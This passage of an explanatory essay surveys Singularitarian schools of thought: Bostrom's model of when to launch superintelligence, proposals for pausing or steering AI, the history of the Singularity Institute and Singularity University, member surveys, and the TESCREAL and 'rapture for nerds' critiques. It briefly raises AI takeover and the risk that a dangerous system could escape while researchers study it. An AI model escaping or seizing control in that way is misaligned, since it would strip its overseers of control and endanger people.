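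Governments did less than even Amodei asked. According to Axios, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks, but neither this agreement nor the accord limits the pace of AI development.

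### What a year of delay costs

Anyone who asks for delay assumes that the extra safety is worth more than the lost time. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known argument for this, though it begins with a reason to hurry. The local supercluster of galaxies could support perhaps 10²³ people at once, so more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling it. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than speed.

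However, galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would use up only a tiny part of the available time, while extinction would forfeit all of it. If a good future would last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years. On this view, almost any gain in safety justifies almost any delay that people could bring about.

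The conclusion changes if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, then launching it now beats never launching it when:

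(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. In 2000, Yudkowsky made a similar argument from the daily death toll.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. In that year, about one person in 40 dies, and each had roughly an even chance of a very long life, so the deaths cost the equivalent of about 1.3 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. But each year of research removes less risk than the one before. The best time to launch is when the risk, P, has fallen to:

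P = (m − n)/(m + r)

Here m is the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and n is the rate after success, 1/1,400. The rate at which research reduces risk, r, is about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. These figures give a P of about 19 percent, so under the rule, people should go ahead even with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone. Reducing the risk to that level from 50 percent takes 9.4 years and raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. Reducing it from 20 percent takes only eight months. Both waits match the table in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

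The result of the same formula depends heavily on whose lives count. Someone who cares about the whole future can use m for the share of its value that each year of waiting puts at risk, with n close to zero. The table starts from a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, on the assumption that superintelligence would end other threats to human survival.

| Who counts | Other yearly risk of extinction | Best wait | Risk at launch |
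|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Ignored | 8 months | 19 percent |
| Everyone over the next billion years | None | 160 years | About 1 in 100 million |
| Everyone over the next billion years | 0.1 percent | 29 years | 0.9 percent |
| Everyone over the next billion years | 1 percent | 8 years | 9 percent |

Safety research is unlikely to keep up that pace for 160 years, so the longest wait is best not taken literally. The last two rows help explain Goertzel's position, because a large enough danger from nanotechnology or biotechnology would give even someone who cares about the distant future a reason to hurry.

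People alive now also differ in how much they would benefit from speed. If the risk again starts at 50 percent, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, is much closer to the second case. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch.

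That last step assumes that poor people would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did and everyone else lived as long as before, the average life expectancy after success would be 176 years, and launching would still raise the average for any risk below 77 percent. But nine people in ten would take that risk without living any longer. If superintelligence instead added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 33 percent. Bostrom also grants that an effective treatment for aging developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait.

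His preferred timing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that researchers would move quickly to a system capable of AGI, then delay its full release for a few months or years. He expects safety work to go fastest during that delay because researchers could study the real system. But a company or country is least likely to wait once it has a working AGI and a rival close behind. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a dangerous enough system might escape while people were studying it.

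Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could push AI work into military programs. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing a jump in progress when it ends. Yudkowsky's proposed limit on computing power, which falls over time, is meant to prevent this. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "a striking evolution" from the caution of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The change is smaller than it looks, because in 2003 he had already written that people who care mainly about existing lives should balance speed against safety. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he says he would not argue that this moral view is correct, a qualification readers can easily miss. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter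 by one of Anthropic's founders, presents the argument under the heading that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström classes the paper as accelerationist and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even if everyone agreed on the best launch date for humanity, the people who launch the system might choose an earlier one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept more. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer, because it could persuade a reckless developer that the odds were now good enough to launch.

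### Ways to steer

A middle group expects the technology to arrive and wants to shape it rather than hurry or stop it. Its members disagree mainly about who should shape it.

In *The Singularity Principles* (2022), David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, proposes 21 principles for managing technologies that could cause catastrophe. Some apply before development starts, such as questioning whether a product is desirable and looking for rare but extreme outcomes. Others require developers to reject opaque designs, allow audits and keep humans in charge. The last group covers enforcement and includes halting development if people don't uphold the principles.

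That makes Wood's pause conditional, so he doesn't need to guess in advance how many months or years are enough. But his rule against opacity would exclude most of today's large neural networks, because their builders can't explain how they work. Someone who applied the rule strictly would end up close to Yudkowsky's position, while someone who treated it as a goal for later could keep developing AI much as now. Wood's plan therefore depends heavily on who decides when a principle has been broken.

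The sociologist James Hughes, who co-founded the IEET, would give that job to democratic governments. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argues that people should be free to enhance themselves, but the state should ensure the technologies are safe and available to everyone. He also supports a basic income as machines take over jobs. These proposals respond to the fear that enhancement would create a sinister elite, and to the problem of the nine people in ten who miss out on longer lives. Hughes has also criticized Singularitarians for thinking like believers in a coming millennium, because people who feel certain of paradise or doom tend to neglect ordinary politics.

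Public provision can distribute the benefits of AI, but it can't by itself keep a superintelligence under control. The drug regulators Hughes takes as a model test products on a few people before approving them for millions. A regulator could test an AI system this way only if people could survive the failures it was looking for. Ordinary politics is also slow, so Hughes's program would work much better in a transition that took decades than in one that took months.

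Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, trusts governments less. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he put the chance that AI would kill everyone at around 10 percent and proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, rather than speeding up all technology as effective accelerationists want. His examples include vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He hopes that a world with strong defenses would not need a powerful government to protect it. Like Kurzweil, he would like people to merge with machines eventually.

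Buterin saw that defenses might not be ready in time. In January 2025, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI computers would contain chips that stopped working unless several international bodies signed a new authorization every week. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a 90 percent cut would set developers back about 20 months, and a 99 percent cut about 40 months. This is much less time than Yudkowsky wants, but everyone would slow down together, which addresses Kurzweil's worry about falling behind. It would also give a few international bodies enormous power, which is mainly what Buterin hoped to avoid by favoring defense. Some tools are also hard to classify as defensive or offensive, since a program that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

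The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue for preparing however fast AI advances. Their *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions would still make decisions at their old speed. If events moved ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

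MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would bring many problems besides AI takeover, such as new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, disputes over resources in space, and disagreement over what rights digital minds should have. They argue that people can't leave all of these problems to a friendly superintelligence, because some will arise before anyone has one and early decisions may be hard to reverse. If one company already controls the superintelligence, for example, it is too late to ask for a fairer distribution of power. They therefore want people to start designing rules and institutions now. Yudkowsky could fairly object that rules for space are useless if AI kills everyone, but people would badly need this work if his ban failed and the machines turned out to be controllable.

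### Where the programs differ

The table compares what each school or author asks for. Yudkowsky appears twice because he and his institute changed course.

| School or author | Route | Pace | Who should decide | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI, then merging with it | Keep going, except in narrow, dangerous areas | Inventors and markets, with targeted rules | Personal health, protective technology |
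| Vinge | Any of four, ideally with people involved | Unstoppable, but safer if slow | Competition leaves little choice | Warning signs, ways to avoid an arms race |
| Yudkowsky in 2000 | Self-improving AI | As fast as possible | The programmers | The AI itself |
| Yudkowsky now | Smarter humans, then safe AI | Worldwide halt | Governments, by treaty | Chip monitoring, human enhancement |
| Goertzel | Open AGI that learns among people | Fast | A decentralized community | Open networks, a new economic system |
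| Effective accelerationism | Whatever wins in competition | As fast as possible | Markets | Fewer regulations |
| De Garis | Godlike machines | Torn, but ranks them above humanity | Humanity, after a public debate | The danger of war |
| Hanson | Cheap copies of workers | Set by the economy | Owners, under existing law | Assets, insurance, secure property rights |
| Wood | AGI under 21 principles | Halt if people break the principles | Experts, the public and lawmakers | Audits, legal frameworks |
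| Hughes | Enhancement for everyone | As fast as safety rules allow | Democratic governments | Public provision, basic income |
| Buterin | Defensive technology, then merging | Fast for defense, with an emergency brake on AI | Many independent groups | Vaccines, secure software, controllable chips |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | An intelligence explosion, probably through AI research | Expect it soon | Many institutions | Rules for power, space and digital minds |

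Differing definitions of the singularity explain most of the differences in the second and last columns. Kurzweil defines it as an expansion of human intelligence, so he needs technology that works inside the brain and advises people to stay alive until it exists. Hanson defines it as a jump in economic growth, so he advises people to own part of the economy. Either man could adopt the other's definition without changing his view of regulation.

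Views about risk explain most of the disagreement over pace. Yudkowsky first demanded speed and later demanded a halt because he came to fear superintelligence, though his definition of the singularity didn't change. Goertzel also expects machines to improve themselves rapidly, but he thinks people can raise them to care about humans.

Politics explains the disagreements over who should decide and whether a pause is worth requesting. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both think human survival is at stake, but they disagree about whether free countries could enforce a broad ban. Their dispute is partly factual, and Yudkowsky's position would weaken if developers learned to train powerful AI on ordinary computers. Hughes and Buterin differ for the more traditional reason that they trust the state to different degrees.

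How much someone values humanity's successors matters most if they expect the worst. De Garis and the Terrans agree that godlike machines might exterminate humanity. A better estimate of the risk would not settle their disagreement, because he ranks the machines above humanity. Bostrom's two papers show a similar split among people who care only about humans. Someone who counts future generations can accept every number in his 2026 model and still want to wait much longer.

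How people define the singularity can indirectly affect how fast they want to reach it, because it changes what they think would keep them safe. Kurzweil expects people to be part of the superintelligence and sees this as their best protection, which a halt would delay. Yudkowsky expects a separate machine with its own goals, so he thinks a halt would protect people.

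## Whether Singularitarianism is one movement

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to halt AI, but in 2006 they helped start the Singularity Summit together. For seven years the conference featured speakers from most of the schools, and outsiders could easily take them for a single movement. Schools can share ancestors, members or a program without sharing all three.

### Two organizations and one word

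The Singularity Institute held the first Summit at Stanford in May 2006, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Kurzweil, Smart, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposes the radical enhancement of humans. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Hanson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the professional skeptic Michael Shermer among the later speakers, so speaking there did not imply belief in the singularity. By 2012 some talks had little to do with the singularity, such as Steven Pinker's on the history of violence and Linda Avey's on personal genomics.

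Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who runs the X Prize Foundation, opened Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley. It granted no degrees. Its main course was a ten-week, $25,000 summer program in which students planned projects meant to help a billion people within ten years. Executives could take a much shorter course.

| | Singularity Institute | Singularity University |
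|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make sure that smarter-than-human AI benefits society | Teach leaders to use fast-improving technologies on humanity's large problems |
| Money | Individual donors, including Thiel | Fees and corporate partners, including Google, Cisco, GE and Nokia |
| Audience | Possible researchers and donors | Students and industry leaders from more than 70 countries |
| Work | Papers and workshops on Friendly AI | Courses on AI, energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design |

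The Singularity Institute and Singularity University also worked on very different scales. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes four people, including Yudkowsky, spending a week in Berkeley on one mathematical problem and producing perhaps one to three papers' worth of results. The institute hoped to raise $230,000 that winter, half from eight donors who had promised to match other gifts. According to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, Google alone had been giving the university $1.5 million a year.

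These differences follow fairly directly from the founders' ideas of the singularity. A founder who believes that technology as a whole is accelerating will think every business leader needs to know about it, while one who believes the outcome depends on the goals of a single self-improving machine will care more about reaching a few good mathematicians than many executives.

In December 2012 the university bought the Summit, the institute's brand and its web address, singularity.org. In the announcement, Singularity University (2012) named Kurzweil, by then its chancellor, and Thiel as the founders of the Summit, but not Yudkowsky. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said there that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. He told his own supporters that the institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement, which was now large enough to hire researchers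 from. Most of the money from the Summit went into a fund for a Friendly AI team, so a brand many people associated with Kurzweil helped pay for Yudkowsky's research.

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it agreed to the change to prevent confusion with the university, and because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one supporter reported that people in the pub who knew the word "singularity" answered "ah, Kurzweil!", and another that almost every journalist mixed up the two organizations. A third joked about a name that would have the institute for or against AI, depending on which seemed the better idea at the time, and the institute has since taken both positions.

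The university grew into a media and training business. It bought the news site Singularity Hub three weeks before it announced the purchase of the Summit (Singularity University, 2012). It lost Google's yearly grant and changed from a nonprofit to a private company. In March 2019, it bought the media company Futurism and described itself as a community that helps leaders apply "exponential technologies" (Singularity University, 2019). It is now called Singularity Group. A hospital manager could benefit from its courses without forming an opinion about superintelligence.

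AI alignment researchers now seldom say "singularity". They use narrower terms, such as "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", so listeners can tell which school's idea they mean. The people who brought "singularity" back into the news in 2026 were mostly company executives.

### How the factions formed

The sale separated two organizations that had always had different purposes, but transhumanists had begun dividing into factions long before. The political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces part of this history in "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat" (2021), from the Extropians' hope of limitless growth to a later preoccupation with human extinction. The fear of superintelligence developed largely among people who had looked forward to it, which helps explain why the two sides still understand each other's arguments so well.

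A second division concerned politics. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism a more academic home than the Extropy Institute. James Hughes, who later ran the association, belonged to its left wing. In "The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination" (2012), he writes that libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board, pushed out the left, and then dominated the movement with the help of Thiel's money.

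Hughes was on the losing side, so his account calls for some caution. But if it is even roughly right, Singularitarians in 2009 were a faction of transhumanism allied with people who distrusted government. That alliance would be hard to rebuild around Yudkowsky's present program, which relies on governments.

### What surveys of believers can show

Hughes also reported surveys of the association's members from the 2000s, which included questions on whether people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical abilities, and whether members would upload their minds if that were the only way to continue as a conscious person. Large majorities accepted the right to enhancement. Members were divided on politics, but more identified as left-wing than as libertarian. This supports Hughes's complaint that the board didn't represent the members, although he wasn't a neutral person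 to run the surveys.

LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, has surveyed its readers since 2009. The 2011 survey received 1,090 replies. About 35 percent of respondents called themselves liberals, 32 percent libertarians and 27 percent socialists. The survey also asked which year the singularity was equally likely to come before or after, if it came at all, and told anyone who thought it too unlikely to leave the question blank. The median answer was 2080. A quarter of the answers were 2050 or earlier, and a quarter were 2150 or later.

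That question can't show how many readers expected a singularity, because its median excluded the firmest doubters. It also didn't define "singularity", so one reader may have given a date for superintelligence and another for Kurzweil's merger. A clearer question was which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. About 18 percent chose an engineered pandemic and 17 percent unfriendly AI, so most of Yudkowsky's own readers did not choose the danger he feared most.

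"How Long Until Human-Level AI?" (2011), by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, surveyed a more expert group, 21 people who attended the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. Respondents estimated when a machine would pass a Turing test, do the work of a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science, and surpass humans. For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones but agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others.

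The survey's respondents agreed most about how to reach AGI. A strong majority thought that designs integrating several methods were more likely to succeed than any single technique. Goertzel, a founder of the conference series, took this approach himself. Companies have since made most of their progress with large neural networks, so of the respondents' views, this one has held up worst so far. The respondents did not share Goertzel's confidence that money would greatly speed up progress. When the survey asked them to imagine enormous extra funding, their typical dates moved by only a few years, which fits poorly with his claim that AGI was ten years away if people really tried.

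In 2009, people working to build AGI, who met regularly and read one another's papers, already disagreed widely about its outcomes, the question that matters most for policy. Baum and the Goertzels asked them how likely a bad result for humanity would be if the first machine to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a company seeking profit. Some thought a bad result unlikely and others thought it more likely than not, and they disagreed about which developer would be the most dangerous.

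None of these groups is a random sample. In a random sample, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points with 21 respondents and 3 points with 1,090. The larger survey isn't necessarily more trustworthy, though, because the margin covers only chance differences in who is selected. It doesn't account for people who joined because they were already convinced, left when they lost interest, or skipped the survey. A few dissenters are enough to prove that a group disagrees, but these surveys can't be used to estimate what share of all Singularitarians holds any view, and nobody has a list of Singularitarians to sample from.

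### Seven outlooks in one bundle

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think these disagreements hide a common worldview. In 2023 they proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents their full paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024, as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

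In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first points to the people that the seven outlooks have in common. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, whose members helped shape effective altruism, which gave rise to longtermism. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Torres adds that the outlooks share a vision in which technology brings abundance, very long lives and a posthuman civilization spread among the stars.

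The evidence for overlapping membership is strong, and the overlap had consequences. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 Summit and used it to meet Thiel, who became one of their first large investors. A conference run by an institute that feared unfriendly AI thus helped start a company that set out to build AGI. This supports Torres's claim that the shared vision is partly why companies pursue AGI. It does less to explain why they spend so much on it today, and Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits.

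Torres and Gebru also trace the bundle to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed, among possible threats to humanity's future, that less intellectually talented people might outbreed the rest. But Bostrom concluded in the same paper that genetic evolution is too slow for this to matter before other technologies overtake it.

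An idea's origins don't determine whether it is right. The charge of eugenics applies most strongly to intelligence amplification, because parents who choose embryos for expected intelligence are practicing what Torres calls "liberal eugenics", even if nobody compels them. It applies much less to Good's feedback loop or Hanson's growth rates, since someone could reject every form of genetic selection and still expect an intelligence explosion.

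Torres already grants that members of the bundle oppose one another on policy, an objection critics often raise. The essay describes a range from "doomers" to "accelerationists" and argues that both believe technology is the way to utopia. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share assumptions that most people would find strange, such as the belief that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

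Brennan's more serious objection is that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a debate to everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres's definitions make this mistake easy. Early in the essay, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. The looser definition covers nearly every longtermist who is also an effective altruist, including those who have never thought about the singularity.

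Globaïa states the thesis more carefully in its digest of the 2024 paper, noting that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views and that the claim is about the ideas driving the race to AGI. That claim is reasonable, but it doesn't justify inferring a person's beliefs from the label.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for the IEET in 2023, went further than Brennan and compared the idea to a conspiracy theory. Yet Hughes had himself described an alliance of libertarians and Singularitarians that captured an organization with a billionaire's support. He and Torres agree to some extent about who knew whom, but Hughes objects to the suggestion that left-wing transhumanists belonged to the same project.

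### A rapture for nerds?

Torres also calls the bundle a secular religion, in which AGI takes the place of God and companies that freeze the dead offer a kind of resurrection. The comparison is much older than the acronym. In 2008 the science writer John Horgan wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds", which refers to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. Horgan thought engineers should work on present problems instead.

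Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argues that the ancient Jews and Christians who wrote apocalypses divided the world into good and evil, felt alienated from it, and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the saved would live in new, purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in popular books by Kurzweil, Moravec and de Garis. These writers see the body as weak and mortal, and expect that machines will soon transform the world and that people will live on in it as software or in better bodies. He also thinks such promises help win money and prestige for research in robotics and AI.

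The religious pattern fits Kurzweil well but Hanson badly, because Hanson's ems (emulated human minds) are poor and overworked, with no prospect of salvation. De Garis predicts something closer to an apocalypse with no heaven after it. Yudkowsky's current view includes a day of judgment, but his remedy is a treaty with inspections.

Kurzweil answers that he came to the subject as an inventor, not in search of a substitute for faith, and that his forecasts come from data on computing. But he doesn't always discourage the comparison to religion. In a dialogue in his 2005 book, he is asked whether this new religion has a God and replies "Not yet, but there will be", meaning a universe saturated with intelligence.

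When Horgan interviewed him in 2016, Yudkowsky said that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalyzing people, which he said never works. He takes the danger of cultishness more seriously, and argued in "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" (2007) that any group with a cause will drift toward cultish behavior unless its members keep working against it. Brennan, replying to Torres, sees nothing sinister in atheists who look for purpose in improving the world, and says that if this makes a community a religion, "I'm all for religion."

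Yudkowsky is right that a resemblance to religion isn't evidence about whether machines will improve themselves. But people who hope for immortality have a motive to believe weak evidence, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully. The comparison with religion is more useful for predicting how believers behave when events go against them, and the schools differ here too. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 although the hardware is behind his schedule, while Yudkowsky reversed his plan.

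### Ancestors, members and programs

Common ancestry, common membership and common policy turn out to be only loosely connected.

| Pair | Origins | Where they met | Policy on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Goertzel | Both former Extropians | Singularity Institute | Opposed: a worldwide halt, or open development |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson | Both on the Extropian mailing list | A shared blog | Opposed: a worldwide halt, or markets under existing law |
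| Yudkowsky and Kurzweil | Separate: the Extropian list, and a career as an inventor | Singularity Summit | Opposed: a worldwide halt, or narrow restrictions |
| Kurzweil and Goertzel | Largely separate | Singularity Summit | Similar: both rejected the 2023 pause |
| Yudkowsky and Torres | Overlapping: Torres is a former longtermist | Only as opponents | Similar: both want to stop it |

Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so the best-known critic of the bundle is closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is. Their reasons differ, because Yudkowsky wants the halt to protect a posthuman future and Torres doesn't want that future at all. Torres and Yudkowsky would disagree about continuing the halt if someone solved the alignment problem, but until then they could both support it.

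Shared origins explain a good deal about how these people argue. Former Extropians tend to accept that minds can run on machines, that the future may be enormous and that arithmetic can settle moral questions, so they can go straight to disputes that would puzzle outsiders. But a history that began with the Extropians would leave out much of Singularitarian thought. Several of the schools' central figures, such as Good, Kurzweil and Valentin Turchin, came from elsewhere, and the accelerationists of 2022 arrived after most of the old institutions had closed or changed their names.

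For about a decade, Singularitarianism had the outward features of a movement, with a conference, an institute, a set of principles and a few shared donors. Even then, its members disagreed about how to reach the singularity and how dangerous it would be. After 2012, the conference and the name belonged to people who trained executives, while the institute kept the activists and dropped "Singularity" from its name. MIRI's staff might still qualify as Singularitarians under the 2000 definition, since they want a good superintelligence eventually and work toward conditions in which someone could build one safely, for now by trying to stop everyone who is building one.
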